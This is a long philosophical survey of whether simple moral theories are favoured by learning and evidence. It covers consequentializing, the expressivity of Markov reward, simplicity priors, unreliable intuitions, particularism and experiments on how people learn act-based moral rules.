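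Dreier thinks that moral theories that give the same verdicts differ only in notation, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. His opponents reply that the theories give different explanations of why acts are right. Breaking a promise might be wrong because it has a bad outcome, or the outcome might be bad only because breaking promises is wrong. A learner trained only on verdicts has no evidence about which explanation is correct. One theory could still be easier for it to express, but that would depend on its vocabulary.

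### Theories that resist the rewriting

If every theory could be consequentialized, consequentialism would be empty. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, shows that it is not. Brown defines consequentialism as the claim that there is exactly one complete ranking of possible worlds such that, in every choice, the right options are the ones that lead to the highest-ranked available world. He then proves that a theory fits this definition if and only if it meets three conditions:

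- Agent neutrality: which worlds are right to choose doesn't depend on who is choosing.
- No moral dilemmas: at least one option is always right.
- Dominance: if x is right and y is wrong in one choice, then y is wrong in every choice where x is available.

A ban on violating rights fails the first condition if it requires each person not to violate rights herself, even when that leads to more violations by others. An absolute ban can fail the second, because every option a person has may violate somebody's rights.

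Satisficing utilitarianism, which allows people to settle for a good enough result, fails the third. In Brown's version, an option is right if it produces at least 80 percent of the well-being of the best one. Suppose the options produce 100, 80 and 120 units. The cutoff is 96, so the option with 100 is right and the option with 80 is wrong. If an option with 60 replaces the one with 120, the cutoff drops to 80, and the option with 80 becomes right even though the option with 100 is still there. No fixed ranking of the options can produce both verdicts.

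A theory that lets people sacrifice their own interests has the same trouble. On Theodore Sider's self-other utilitarianism, an act is right if it is best for everyone or best for everyone except the agent. Suppose the agent can give one unit of well-being each to herself and a stranger, or one unit to only one of them. Giving it only to herself is wrong, but giving it only to the stranger is right because no option does more for others. If she can't benefit both, the two remaining options produce equal totals, so both are right.

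Defenders of consequentializing have answers to some of these objections. A separate ranking for each agent would accommodate the ban on violating rights, but Brown objects that there is then no single good that everyone ought to maximize. Howard, in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, argues that even agent-neutral value is consistent with such constraints. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two replies about dilemmas. Dreier considers theories with dilemmas implausible, so he doesn't mind excluding them. Martin Peterson would allow circular rankings, in which every option loses to another, as in rock-paper-scissors.

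Whether a moral theory can be consequentialized has little to do with its length. Satisficing utilitarianism can't be consequentialized, but it adds only one number to ordinary utilitarianism, so it should be only a few bits longer. A code of ten thousand impersonal rules could pass all three of Brown's tests.

### Rules that no Markov reward can express

Reinforcement learning usually specifies goals with a Markov reward function, which is more restrictive than Brown's rankings. It assigns a number to what the agent does in its current state, regardless of how the agent got there. The agent then maximizes the expected sum of these numbers, usually with later ones discounted. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) tested what these functions can express in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. In the simplest version of their problem, someone divides all policies into acceptable and unacceptable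 ones. A reward function expresses the division if the acceptable policies tie for the highest expected sum and every other policy scores lower. They proved that in some environments, there are divisions that no Markov reward function can express.

Taking turns is an example. A parent has a spare ticket for each of two concerts and wants to take a different child to each, either Mia and then Leo or Leo and then Mia. A Markov reward function that ignores the past has four numbers, one for taking each child to each concert. Suppose both fair schedules reach the highest possible total, T. Together they use each of the four numbers once, so the numbers add up to 2T. The two unfair schedules, Mia twice and Leo twice, also use each number once, so their totals add up to 2T as well. Since neither total can exceed T, both must equal T. Any such reward function that makes both fair schedules optimal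 therefore makes the unfair ones optimal too.

Abel and colleagues give an example with the same structure, and another in which an agent on a grid may move in any direction as long as it always moves in the same one. They also describe a less interesting failure, in which a reward function can't distinguish two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. That would matter to a virtue ethicist who thinks worse of someone for what they would have done in a situation that never came up.

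Abel and colleagues found such failures in nearly every setting they tested. They drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and checked whether a reward function could express each set, using an algorithm that finds one whenever it exists. The share of sets that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Knowing the environment also matters, because a task can be expressible in each of two environments separately even when no single reward function works in both.

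A richer vocabulary removes many of the obstacles. If the state at the second concert records who went to the first, a reward of 1 for taking the other child is enough. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) notes that constructing a new state in this way can resolve one of the original counterexamples. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) shows that multidimensional rewards can characterize every non-degenerate set of deterministic policies.

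The rule "take turns" is two words long in English, but it is impossible to state in one reward language and easy to state in a slightly larger one. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares eleven such languages, including temporal logic and programs that produce rewards, and rates many of them as more expressive than Markov reward. Few people have measured how long particular goals are in each language. Abel and Ho say that description length has so far been somewhat absent from accounts of preferences.

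### Are human values complicated?

A separate debate concerns how complex people's actual values are, whichever moral theory is correct. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Fake Utility Functions*, complains about readers who looked for a single rule from which all ethics follows. He writes that a utility function can have any number of terms, and that human values have many terms and therefore high Kolmogorov complexity. He describes the brain as implementing "a thousand shards of desire". Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, defend a similar thesis with thought experiments from moral philosophy and evidence from moral psychology, the psychology of motivation and neuroeconomics.

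The thesis allows that simple values are possible. Someone could build an agent that pursues a short, cleanly stated goal. But people didn't evolve to pursue such a goal, and since few possible goals are short, it would be a coincidence if human goals were.

A moral theory can be short even if human values are complex. "Satisfy people's preferences as far as possible" takes few bits to state because it doesn't specify what those preferences are. A system that follows this principle has to infer them, which raises the problem discussed in the previous section. Muehlhauser and Helm themselves recommend theories based on ideal preferences. Reducing Suffering's *machine ethics and preference utilitarianism* treats precision as a reason for choosing one ethical system over another, since most value systems are too vague for a machine to apply.

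The opposing view is that human values are low-dimensional. It says that what people want comes down to a small number of quantities, and that their inconsistency is what one would expect if the brain compresses its goals and loses some detail on the way. The main argument for hoping so is about sample size. Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng studied a learner that watches an expert whose reward is a weighted sum of k known features. To match the expert to within ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, it is enough to see m demonstrations, where

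m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

and γ is the discount factor. With ε = 0.1, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, ten features call for about 120 million demonstrations. A thousand features call for about 21 billion, or roughly 180 times as many. Proponents conclude that learning values may be feasible if k is small and hopeless if it is large. They also suggest a test. If about ten dimensions matter, then predictions of a person's choices should improve quickly over the first 150 or so comparisons and slowly after that.

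The formula shows that 21 billion demonstrations are sufficient, but a learner might need far fewer, so the figure doesn't show that complex values are unlearnable. More importantly, the formula assumes the learner already has the features. If one of the ten is "fairness", the learner must already be able to compute how fair any situation is. Ten weights at 16 bits each take only 160 bits, but that leaves out the bits needed to define the features.

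The same confusion arises with neural networks. A direction in a language model's internal activity can point to goodness without describing it. Some people nonetheless cite experiments in which a single direction seems to track good and bad as evidence that goodness is simple. A model may well have a direction for elephants too, but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending one 16-bit number, because the number means something only to a system that already has the rest of the network.

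One fair reply is that the rest of the network is finite. A model with 8 billion weights at 8 bits each takes up 8 gigabytes, or 64 billion bits, so any decent grasp of goodness it has must fit in that space along with everything else it knows. This is a real upper limit, but it leaves plenty of room for the complexity thesis to be true.

A person's values depend on a lifetime of experience as well as on built-in drives, and that experience may take far more bits to describe than the drives do. This weakens another argument for simplicity, which is that the genome has room for only a limited set of drives. A short description of the drives doesn't guarantee a short description of the values that develop from them.

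### Choosing the prior can choose the theory

Even if everyone agreed on which rules fit the verdicts, the probability of utilitarianism under a simplicity prior could be almost any number, depending on which universal machine defines the prior.

The proof constructs a second machine, V, from an ordinary universal machine, U. V outputs the utilitarian rule if a program begins with 0, and runs the rest of the program on U if it begins with ten 1s. V can compute everything that U can, so it is also universal. But a random string of bits begins with 0 half the time and with ten 1s only once in 1,024 times. As long as the utilitarian rule fits the verdicts, it therefore gets at least 99.8 percent of the probability. Requiring more 1s brings that figure arbitrarily close to 100 percent. If V is built to output a rival rule that also fits, instead of the utilitarian one, the probability of utilitarianism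 falls below 0.2 percent.

The construction works for any event that some but not all of the fitting rules would bring about. For example, if even one disastrous value function would pass every test during an AI system's training, some simplicity prior makes disaster nearly certain, and another makes it very unlikely.

Rathmanner and Hutter's short-interpreter test does little to exclude V, even though V is an artificial machine. An interpreter for V has to contain the rule that V favors, so the test works well against machines that favor a very long rule. But a moral theory that takes 20 or 80 bits adds almost nothing to the interpreter. A more practical approach is to choose the machine that best matches how a particular system learns, so that functions the system learns easily get short programs. The prior then becomes an empirical question, and we can no longer expect simplicity to favor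 one moral theory regardless of the learner.

### Short to state, slow to apply

Description length leaves out running time, and a theory that is short to state can take very long to apply. *On the computational complexity of ethics* (Stenseke, 2024) illustrates this with a salad bar. One way to make a salad is to choose every ingredient that tastes good on its own. This requires one step per ingredient, but it may combine ingredients that taste bad together, such as sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple. Another way is to consider every possible combination and choose the best. That instruction is just as short, but 30 ingredients make 1,073,741,823 salads. At one per second, imagining them all would take about 34 years.

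Suppose a charity is choosing among 30 projects that help or hinder one another. "Choose the combination that does the most good" is a complete instruction, but following it exactly may be infeasible. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size. The time needed to try every combination grows faster than that, because each additional project doubles the work.

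Rules sometimes do better, since checking whether an act is a lie seems easier than predicting its effects on everyone. But Stenseke finds serious difficulties for all three main traditions. For consequentialism, they come from combinations of actions and uncertain chains of cause and effect. For deontology, they come from very general rules and the logic needed to apply them, and for virtue ethics, from the difficulty of learning. Most of the problems are intractable, and some are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves every case. Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible.

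This matters for predicting what a learner will pick up. A network that has to answer in a fraction of a second can't run a 34-year search, even if the search program is tiny. At best it can learn a fast approximation, which may take many more bits than the principle itself. A long table of ready-made answers is the extreme case, since looking up an answer takes almost no time.

In *Ethics, Aesthetics and Computational Creativity*, Daniel Brown and Dan Ventura consider treating logical depth, which is roughly how long the shortest programs for an object take to run, as one mark of a good ethical system. The idea is that a good legal code condenses a great deal of thought into a few pages. They note that brevity alone is clearly not enough, because a code like "kill all who oppose us" is very short.

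Adding depth doesn't solve the problem. Brown and Ventura describe a program trained on past cases about slavery that all presuppose slavery is legitimate. It might compress the cases well and reason about new ones with sophistication, without ever testing that presupposition. They also imagine a civil code for property disputes and a second under which the other party always gets the property. The two codes are essentially equal by every measure of complexity.

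## The argument that unreliable intuitions favor simple moral theories

Philosophers test moral theories against their own intuitions, some of which are probably wrong, so they have much the same problem as the program that learned from cases about slavery. One response is to trust intuitions less and simple principles more. This could strengthen the case for utilitarianism, which looks simple but often has implications that people find repugnant.

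Hanson (2002), in *Why Health Is Not Special*, compares moral theorizing to drawing a curve through points on a graph, where the points are intuitions about particular cases and the curve is a set of moral principles. A sufficiently complicated curve can pass through every point, but a straight line will miss many, and whoever draws it has to explain the misses as errors in the data. Beckstead (2013), in a dissertation on the importance of shaping the far future, takes the comparison literally. He holds that intuitions are data and that people should use them to update their confidence in moral theories by the ordinary rules of probability.

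### From noisy data to simple principles

The argument starts from the claim that moral intuitions are often wrong. People in the past confidently defended slavery, and Beckstead infers that people today are probably confident in some mistaken moral views too. Experiments also reveal errors. In one, people would pay about as much to spare 9,000 people a kidney stone as to spare 90,000. Philosophers' intuitions also seem unreliable. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order in which philosophers read a set of cases affected their judgments.

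Some confident judgments even contradict each other. Beckstead gives an example based on work by the philosopher Larry Temkin. In the first scenario, two people receive painful electric shocks for nine years. In the second, four people receive them for 8.1 years, and each later scenario doubles the number of people and cuts the duration by a tenth. Every step seems to make things worse. But by the 200th scenario, each victim suffers for about a fifth of a second, and that seems less bad than two people suffering for nine years, however many victims there are. If "worse than" is transitive, these judgments can't all be true.

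Peter Railton and others have argued that moral intuitions come from sophisticated learning systems, which might suggest that these intuitions deserve more trust. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* replies that philosophers who appeal to an intuition still have to give reasons to trust it. A sophisticated learning system can still have learned from bad examples.

The next step in the argument is that noisier data should make people rely more on their priors. Beckstead explains this with two extremes. A scientist whose observations come from God, and so contain no errors, can reject any hypothesis that doesn't fit them exactly. If the measuring device always reads "6", the scientist has only prior beliefs to go on. Hanson adds that noise favors simple curves in particular, because large errors scatter the data points and hide any small bends in the true curve.

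The last premise is that the prior favors simple theories. Beckstead doesn't defend this premise, and notes that Temkin and Thomas Nagel doubt that simplicity deserves much weight in ethics. He claims only that people who already value simplicity should find simple theories more plausible once they learn how unreliable intuitions are. For example, someone undecided between rule consequentialism and a deontology with many separate duties might move toward rule consequentialism.

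But other theories can also gain. Beckstead's examples include a deontologist who moves from a complicated account of when harming is permissible to the simpler doctrine of double effect, which distinguishes intended harm from foreseen harm. A prior also contains hunches and views about the nature of morality, so someone with a strong hunch that rights are fundamental might end up further from utilitarianism. Hanson says distrust of intuitions "might, but need not" lead to a theory as simple and general as utilitarianism.

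Hanson's own application is more modest. Many people feel that denying health care to the poor is especially wrong, and he traces such feelings partly to an evolved habit of showing loyalty to allies by caring for them when they are sick. He treats the accidental origin of these feelings and their hidden bias toward one's own group as signs of error. He advises fitting principles to more trustworthy intuitions from other areas and then applying those principles to health.

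### How many judgments it takes

Suppose a simple theory starts 60 bits ahead of a complex one, as theory A did in the 200-verdict example. Its prior odds are then 2 to the power of 60, or about a billion billion to one. Suppose also that people judge each disputed case correctly with probability r, and that their errors are independent. A judgment that agrees with the complex theory has probability r if that theory is true and 1 − r if the simple one is. It therefore moves the odds toward the complex theory by

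log₂(r / (1 − r)) bits.

If intuitions are 90 percent reliable, each contrary judgment provides 3.17 bits of evidence against the simple theory, so 19 of them overturn its lead. If they are 60 percent reliable, each provides only 0.58 bits, and overturning the lead takes 103 judgments.

| Reliability of each judgment | Bits per contrary judgment | Contrary judgments needed | Disputed cases needed on average, if the complex theory is true |
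|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.17 | 19 | about 24 |
| 75% | 1.58 | 38 | about 76 |
| 60% | 0.58 | 103 | about 513 |

The last column is larger because some judgments will mistakenly favor the simple theory, and each of these cancels a correct one. At 60 percent reliability, people get two disputed cases wrong for every three they get right, so on average four of every five judgments cancel out.

Noise in moral judgments can limit how much they reduce a simple theory's prior advantage, but it can't increase that advantage. If judgments were no better than coin tosses, the simple theory would keep exactly the odds it started with. The argument therefore depends heavily on the size of the prior advantage, and the 60-bit advantage here would disappear if "welfare" took 60 bits to define.

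A few counterexamples shouldn't be enough to reject a theory that does well elsewhere. Beckstead asks whether anyone would reject a curve for missing five points from a process that is 60 percent reliable. On the figures above, those five misses are slightly weaker evidence against the curve than one miss from a process that is 90 percent reliable. Yet he has seen philosophers reject hedonism about well-being mainly because of Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give people any pleasant experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. Williamson (2023), in *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom*, uses the term "error-fragility" for the danger that, when theories are tested this way, one mistaken verdict can eliminate a true universal claim. Powers, in *Moral Overfitting*, argues that philosophers also risk the reverse mistake of building models that follow intuitions too closely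 and reproduce their errors.

### When the judgments share a mistake

The calculation assumed independent errors, but moral errors probably aren't independent. Beckstead illustrates the difference with two compasses. The first is often off by as much as 90 degrees, but equally often in either direction, so many readings average out to north. Someone then sets the second to hover around a single reading from the first. Averaging the second compass's readings gives a precise answer that is probably wrong.

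This matters when a philosopher defends a counterexample by citing its many variations. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that a single bias makes people reject the simple theory's verdict in every version of Transplant, whether or not the theory is true. Then even if the theory is true, the probability of an unbroken run of contrary judgments is at least 10 percent. The run's probability under a rival theory is at most 100 percent, so the evidence favors the rival by at most ten to one, or 3.3 bits. A thousand versions of Transplant therefore provide hardly more evidence than one independent judgment that is 90 percent reliable.

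Under the same assumption, overcoming 60 bits would take at least 19 kinds of counterexample, each with a separate possible bias. If a single bias could explain people's intuitions about all of them, the limit applies to their combined evidence. Even a one-in-a-million chance of such a bias would cap that evidence at about 20 bits, and the simple theory would remain more probable whatever people's intuitions were. A prior that strong needs very good support, and an arbitrary choice of language can't provide it.

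Beckstead does think a single counterexample can be powerful. In Derek Parfit's Hell One, some people suffer terribly. Hell Two adds many more people who suffer slightly less. Average utilitarianism ranks Hell Two higher because average suffering is lower. People drawn to that theory were mostly thinking about happy lives, didn't intend this result, and are sure that adding miserable lives makes things worse. Beckstead says a counterexample like this is often enough to defeat a theory that works well in other cases.

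What counts as noise also depends on the learner's goal. Hanson and Beckstead want to find the moral truth, so for them a bias that everyone shares is an error. A program that predicts people's verdicts should reproduce that bias, so only random noise in the verdicts justifies a simpler rule. The argument for distrusting widely shared intuitions therefore doesn't show that a network trained on those intuitions will learn utilitarianism.

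### Screening intuitions for bias

Huemer (2008), in *Revisionary Intuitionism*, reaches a similar conclusion without a simplicity prior. He thinks all moral knowledge rests on intuitions, but wants to discount those that evolution, culture, emotion or self-interest could easily have distorted. These influences mostly affect intuitions about particular cases and mid-level rules, such as the rule against adultery. They have less effect on intuitions about very abstract principles, because our ancestors probably did little abstract reasoning and few cultures take a clear position on such principles.

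Abstract principles can also mislead, because people tend to test them only against typical cases. For example, the principle that an effect would not have happened without its cause sounds right, but it fails when two assassins shoot at the same man and one bullet arrives first. That shot killed him, though he would have died without it. Huemer therefore puts most trust in what he calls formal intuitions, such as transitivity, which constrain moral theories without implying that anything is good or bad.

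He shows how such principles could count against deontology. Suppose one act takes 1 unit of well-being from Pat and gives Quinn 2, while another takes 1 from Quinn and gives Pat 2. Suppose also that each act harms someone in a way that a deontologist forbids even when another person gains somewhat more. Each act is then wrong, but doing both leaves Pat and Quinn each 1 unit better off and so seems permissible. This conflicts with the formal principle that if it is wrong to do A, and wrong to do B given that one does A, then it is wrong to do both.

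A deontologist can reject the principle, condemn the pair of acts, or say that the second act is no longer a forbidden kind of harm once someone has done the first. The last reply has some appeal because Quinn would presumably accept a small loss if the two acts together benefit her. Huemer leaves these replies for later work and says only that the best resolution may well favor consequentialism.

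Beckstead is less confident in general principles, and thinks that both they and judgments about cases are less reliable than most people believe. The series of shocks supports his view, because transitivity, a general principle, is one of the claims that produce the contradiction. Huemer could still keep transitivity and reject one of the judgments about shocks, but he would need to show that abstract reflection produces fewer shared mistakes than reactions to cases do.

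Huemer also answers the objection that reflection is useless if most intuitions are false. In his example, a detective separately interviews six witnesses to a robbery. Two report the same license plate, and the other four each report a different one. Most of the witnesses must be wrong, yet the detective can be confident in the matching plate, because the chance of any two giving the same wrong number at random is about one in 145 million. Intuitions that fit together might support each other in the same way. But the inference requires that the witnesses haven't talked to each other, and people who grew up in the same culture may share intuitions because they have influenced each other.

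### Does simplicity point to moral truth?

The unreliability of intuitions doesn't by itself explain why a simple theory would be more likely to be true. Zhao, in *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?*, starts with an everyday case. If two students hand in identical essays, they probably worked together, because it would be an incredible coincidence if each had written the same essay alone. The simpler explanation, with one cause instead of two, makes the evidence far more probable.

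Zhao applies the same reasoning to moral facts, for example that injuring people, breaking promises and failing to return kindness are all wrong. If each kind of act has its own independent moral status, n kinds of act allow 2ⁿ combinations of right and wrong. If a single feature explains all the verdicts and there are m candidate features, only m combinations are possible. With ten kinds of act and 20 features, the observed combination has a probability of 1 in 1,024 on the first hypothesis and 1 in 20 on the second. The evidence favors the unified theory by about 51 to 1, or nearly 6 bits.

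This figure depends on treating each duty as a coin toss. A pluralist who was 90 percent sure of each duty in advance would give the observed combination a probability of 0.9 to the power of 10, or 35 percent, which would favor pluralism over the unified theory by 7 to 1. A defender of the unified theory could object that the pluralist's confidence comes from the same intuitions being used as evidence, so the pluralist is counting them twice. That objection is fair, but a coin toss isn't a neutral starting point either. Zhao accepts that people can reasonably disagree about the prior probability of a complex moral truth and about how far to trust ordinary judgments.

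The argument also requires moral realism, which Zhao defines broadly as the view that there are moral truths in a demanding sense, even if they depend on human minds. If there are no such truths, a simple theory can't be more likely to match them, and Zhao finds the other reasons for valuing simplicity weak. Convenience is a weak reason because a simple theory can be slow to apply, while most everyday judgments take no effort. A taste for tidy theories would be a poor reason to condemn other people for not killing one person to save five.

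Some anti-realists, known as quasi-realists, speak of moral truths while holding that moral claims express attitudes. Zhao doubts that they can use the argument, because they would first have to show that attitudes such as disapproval obey the laws of probability. This problem doesn't arise for a learner that only predicts verdicts, because the verdicts exist whether or not moral facts do.

### Judging without principles

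Particularists reject the attempt to fit moral principles to our intuitions, however complex the principles are. Berker's *Particular Reasons* contrasts them with monists, who accept one fundamental principle, and pluralists, who accept several. On the particularist view, even 207 principles wouldn't be enough. Jonathan Dancy supports this view by arguing that whether a fact counts as a reason for or against an act depends on the context. Nate Jackson's *Moral Particularism and the Role of Imaginary Cases* (2016) recounts two of Dancy's examples. Having borrowed a book is normally a reason to return it, but not if the lender had stolen it. When a father has to hurt his daughter to get a pin out of her heel, Dancy thinks the pain doesn't count against the act at all.

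A simplicity prior can't settle this dispute fairly, because it assumes much of what particularists deny.

In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue from how people learn moral words, rather than from simplicity, that right acts must share some pattern. People learn words like "right" from a limited number of examples and apply them to new cases. If right acts had nothing in common that anyone could describe in non-moral terms, the examples would give no guidance about the next case, as in the classical no-free-lunch theorem. But people do learn these words and use them in similar ways.

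Particularists use the term "shapelessness" for the opposite claim, that no such pattern exists. Tsu defends this claim in *Shapelessness and predication* and finds no compelling argument against it in the work of Jackson, Pettit and Smith.

Their argument makes it hard to see how moral competence could exist without some regularity for learners to pick up, but a pattern can be learnable without being short. People recognize thousands of faces, and nobody can write down the rule they use. A child starts learning with a brain that already notices some similarities and ignores others, and a full description of the pattern might have to include much of that brain. The argument therefore doesn't rule out that morality is too complicated for any list of principles a philosopher could write.

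Gilbert Harman also suggested that a learner might judge new cases without forming a general rule, even an unconscious one. Statisticians call this transduction. An inductive learner uses old cases to find a rule, then applies it to any new case. A transductive learner considers the old cases and a particular set of new ones together, and labels only the new ones. Suppose a hospital committee has verdicts on ten past cases and must decide five new ones. If the 15 cases fall into two clusters, the committee can give each new case the verdict that the old cases in its cluster received. A different batch of new cases might have produced different clusters, and so changed some of the verdicts.

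Statistical learning theory shows that transduction, which classifies new cases directly from known ones, sometimes works better than first inferring a general rule. Harman concluded that a moral judgment can be reasonable even if the person making it accepts no exceptionless principle that implies it. Whether people reason this way is a difficult empirical question. A transductive learner still needs a bias to determine which cases count as similar. That bias may well favor simple clusters, but a preference about how to group cases needn't favor any moral theory.

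### Making exceptions for fanatical verdicts

Simple theories sometimes have implications that even their supporters find absurd. Suppose a stranger promises to create 10⁵⁰ happy lives in exchange for your wallet. If you think there is even one chance in 10⁴⁰ that he can do it, maximizing expected value requires you to hand it over. Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it lets tiny probabilities of enormous benefits dominate a decision.

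*Against being fanatical*, a post from the blog Irrational Community, argues that since nobody gives simplicity infinite weight, people can accept a less simple rule, such as "maximize expected value, except in cases like the stranger's offer". The post compares this with threshold deontology, under which people follow moral rules until the consequences of doing so become bad enough.

The exception takes many bits to state. Suppose it takes 30, including a definition of which cases it covers. A single intuition then justifies adding the exception only if the chance that the intuition is mistaken is below about one in a billion. Ten independent judgments, each 90 percent reliable, would also be enough, but intuitions about wild promises from strangers probably share any bias they have.

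The post would give some cases extra weight because they are more important. That makes sense when choosing a policy, since a rare mistake can be disastrous, but it doesn't make the exception more likely to be true, because a case's importance is not evidence about its right answer. A commenter complained that the proposal has no mathematical formulation or worked example, and the post concedes that it doesn't specify exactly where the exception should begin.

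Beckstead is sympathetic to simple theories but reaches a similar compromise. He shows that avoiding fanaticism means either refusing very small risks even for enormous gains or ranking options in a circle. All these choices seem terrible to him. In practice, he recommends maximizing expected value without limit where that seems plausible and using a more cautious method elsewhere. He presents this as the best that people with limited understanding can do, without claiming that it is ultimately correct.

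### Theories as ways of updating

Curve-fitting means judging a moral theory by how well it accounts for a fixed set of intuitions. On another view, a moral theory is a compressed record of past judgments together with a method for revising them. Asking which theory is correct is then a little like asking which sorting algorithm is correct, since they all produce sorted lists but some are faster on certain kinds of list. Consequentializing can give two theories the same verdicts, but people using them may revise those verdicts differently as they learn more.

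Suppose biologists discover that fish feel much more pain than anyone thought. A utilitarian keeps the same principle and changes one estimate, which changes the verdicts on fishing, aquariums and serving fish in restaurants. Someone who follows a code of specific rules may have to amend several of them, and a virtue ethicist may gradually come to see some ordinary treatment of fish as cruel. One could measure the difference by counting the bits needed to turn the old theory into the new one, instead of the bits needed to state either from scratch.

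The same flexibility is dangerous when the new information is false. If a utilitarian official believes a forged report that a massacre would prevent a war, that one bad estimate can reverse many moral verdicts, whereas a fixed rule against massacres would still forbid it. The same stability makes rules slow to adapt, and a culture's picture of the virtues can preserve its prejudices.

These comparisons complicate the case for simple principles, although they are theoretical. Nobody seems to have measured how people who hold these theories revise their views. Hanson and Beckstead argue that unreliable intuitions are a reason to give simple theories more credence. But even if utilitarianism is true, people have a reason to act on fixed rules when their estimates of consequences are also unreliable, or when they deal with others who try to manipulate those estimates.

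## Experiments on how people learn moral rules

Most people learn moral rules while growing up, from a modest number of episodes in which adults scold them for some things and not for others. Few arrive at their moral views by testing abstract principles against intuitions. The curve-fitting argument says that learners with unreliable data should favor simple, general principles. But in experiments by the philosopher Shaun Nichols and several colleagues, people who saw examples of an unfamiliar rule did the opposite, assuming that the rule forbade doing something but not letting it happen.

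### Why five examples can favor a narrow rule

Suppose a girl at a new school sees teachers scold five pupils, each for hurting someone. The rule may be act-based, forbidding pupils to hurt people but not to let them get hurt, or consequence-based, forbidding both. Suppose there are 20 ways to hurt someone and 20 ways to stand by while someone gets hurt, and each scolding is a random draw from whatever the rule forbids. Any particular way of hurting someone then has a probability of 1/20 under the act-based rule and 1/40 under the consequence-based one. Each scolding favors the narrower, act-based rule by 2 to 1, so five favor it by 2^5, or 32, to 1.

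Psychologists call this the size principle. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, write the probability of n examples D under a hypothesis h as

p(D|h) = (1 / size(h))ⁿ,

where size(h) measures how many cases h covers. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, illustrates the idea with a friend who picks a die with somewhere between 6 and 10 sides and rolls it 12 times without ever getting more than 5. Any of the dice could do that, but a six-sided die is about 460 times as likely as a ten-sided one to produce exactly those rolls.

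In MDL terms, the narrow rule in the school example saves one bit per scolding. Encoding each scolding means specifying what the pupil did, and picking one possibility out of 20 takes one bit less than picking one out of 40. This saving is in L(D|H), the bits for the data given the hypothesis, not in the prior. The narrow rule may well take more bits to state. If it takes three more, a simplicity prior favors the wide rule by 8 to 1 at the start. The two rules are even after three scoldings, and the narrow one leads by 4 to 1 after five.

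Research on how infants learn sound patterns provides a clear example of a narrow rule that is also the longer one. In *Learning multiple rules simultaneously*, Frank and Tenenbaum model infants who hear three-syllable sequences. With ten syllables to choose from, 100 sequences end in "di" and 100 begin with the same syllable twice, but only ten do both. Each sequence that does both therefore favors the combined rule by 10 to 1 over either single rule, even though the combined rule is longer because it includes both.

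Children seem to follow the size principle when they learn words. Lopez (2018), in *Learning Moral Rules*, describes an experiment by Xu and Tenenbaum with three- and four-year-olds. Children who heard a new word for one Dalmatian applied it to dogs in general, but children who heard it for three Dalmatians applied it only to Dalmatians. If the word meant "dog", three Dalmatians in a row would be a suspicious coincidence. It was still far from settled whether the principle was a general law, so Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, devised a more direct test and found support for it across varied datasets.

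### From scoldings to act-based rules

*Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) uses the size principle to explain why people draw such fine moral distinctions. One rival explanation is that emotions trigger people's non-utilitarian judgments. Another is that children are born with a moral grammar, much as Noam Chomsky thought they were born with a grammar for language. John Mikhail, who defends the innate grammar, finds it implausible that children could learn to distinguish means from side effects through experience or teaching, because the concepts are so abstract.

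Nichols and colleagues think that children have enough evidence to infer what a moral rule covers. According to May, everyday experience and recorded conversations suggest that adults often tell children only what the children themselves should or shouldn't do. Partington and colleagues cite an analysis of conversations between parents and children in which explicit moral instruction was rare and was typically just "no!" or "don't!". Lopez, who worked on the 2016 paper, adds that a parent may scold a boy more for taking a playmate's cookie than for failing to share his own. A child who never hears anyone complain about an omission can infer that the rule leaves omissions out, without an adult explaining it.

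In the experiments, participants saw examples of people breaking an unfamiliar rule and then judged new cases. According to *Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about the paper, the examples showed someone doing something that caused a certain outcome. Participants extended the rule to similar cases with other actions and outcomes. But they didn't think failing to prevent such an outcome broke the rule unless the examples included omissions.

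The same reasoning can produce other parts of common-sense morality. Intended harms are a subset of foreseen harms. Someone who makes a classmate cry to create a diversion also foresees the crying, but someone who sets off a fire alarm may foresee that a classmate will cry without intending it. A child who hears complaints only about intended harms should infer the narrower rule against intended harm, as in the doctrine of double effect. Rules can also protect only some people. Partington and colleagues mention an anthropologist's report that the Mbuti, a people of central Africa, thought it wrong to steal from each other but fine to steal from villagers.

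A principle of minimizing harm, however it comes about, covers more cases than any of these rules, so each example of ordinary, deliberate wrongdoing counts slightly against it. But a single scolding for standing by would rule out the act-based rule completely, however many examples had favored it.

### Where the default comes from

Participants in the 2016 experiments inferred that a rule was act-based after a single example of someone intentionally causing an outcome. The size principle alone doesn't explain this. With the numbers from the school, a learner who started out undecided would be only two-thirds sure after one example, so participants probably expected an act-based rule before they saw any examples.

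Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, propose that people acquire this expectation from the rules they already know, most of which are act-based. They call it an overhypothesis, the philosopher Nelson Goodman's term for a generalization about other generalizations. For example, someone who has opened several bags of marbles and found only one color in each will guess from one marble that the rest of a new bag is the same color.

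Ayars and Nichols tested the proposal in three studies:

- Participants learned either three act-based rules or three consequence-based ones, and then a new rule. Those who had learned consequence-based rules were more likely to think that the new rule also forbade allowing the outcome.
- Other participants learned either one consequence-based rule or three. Those who had learned three were more likely to expect another.
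- In the last study, participants read about laws that either covered only certain acts or also punished accidents. Those who read about the laws on accidents were more likely to think that a new rule covered accidents too.

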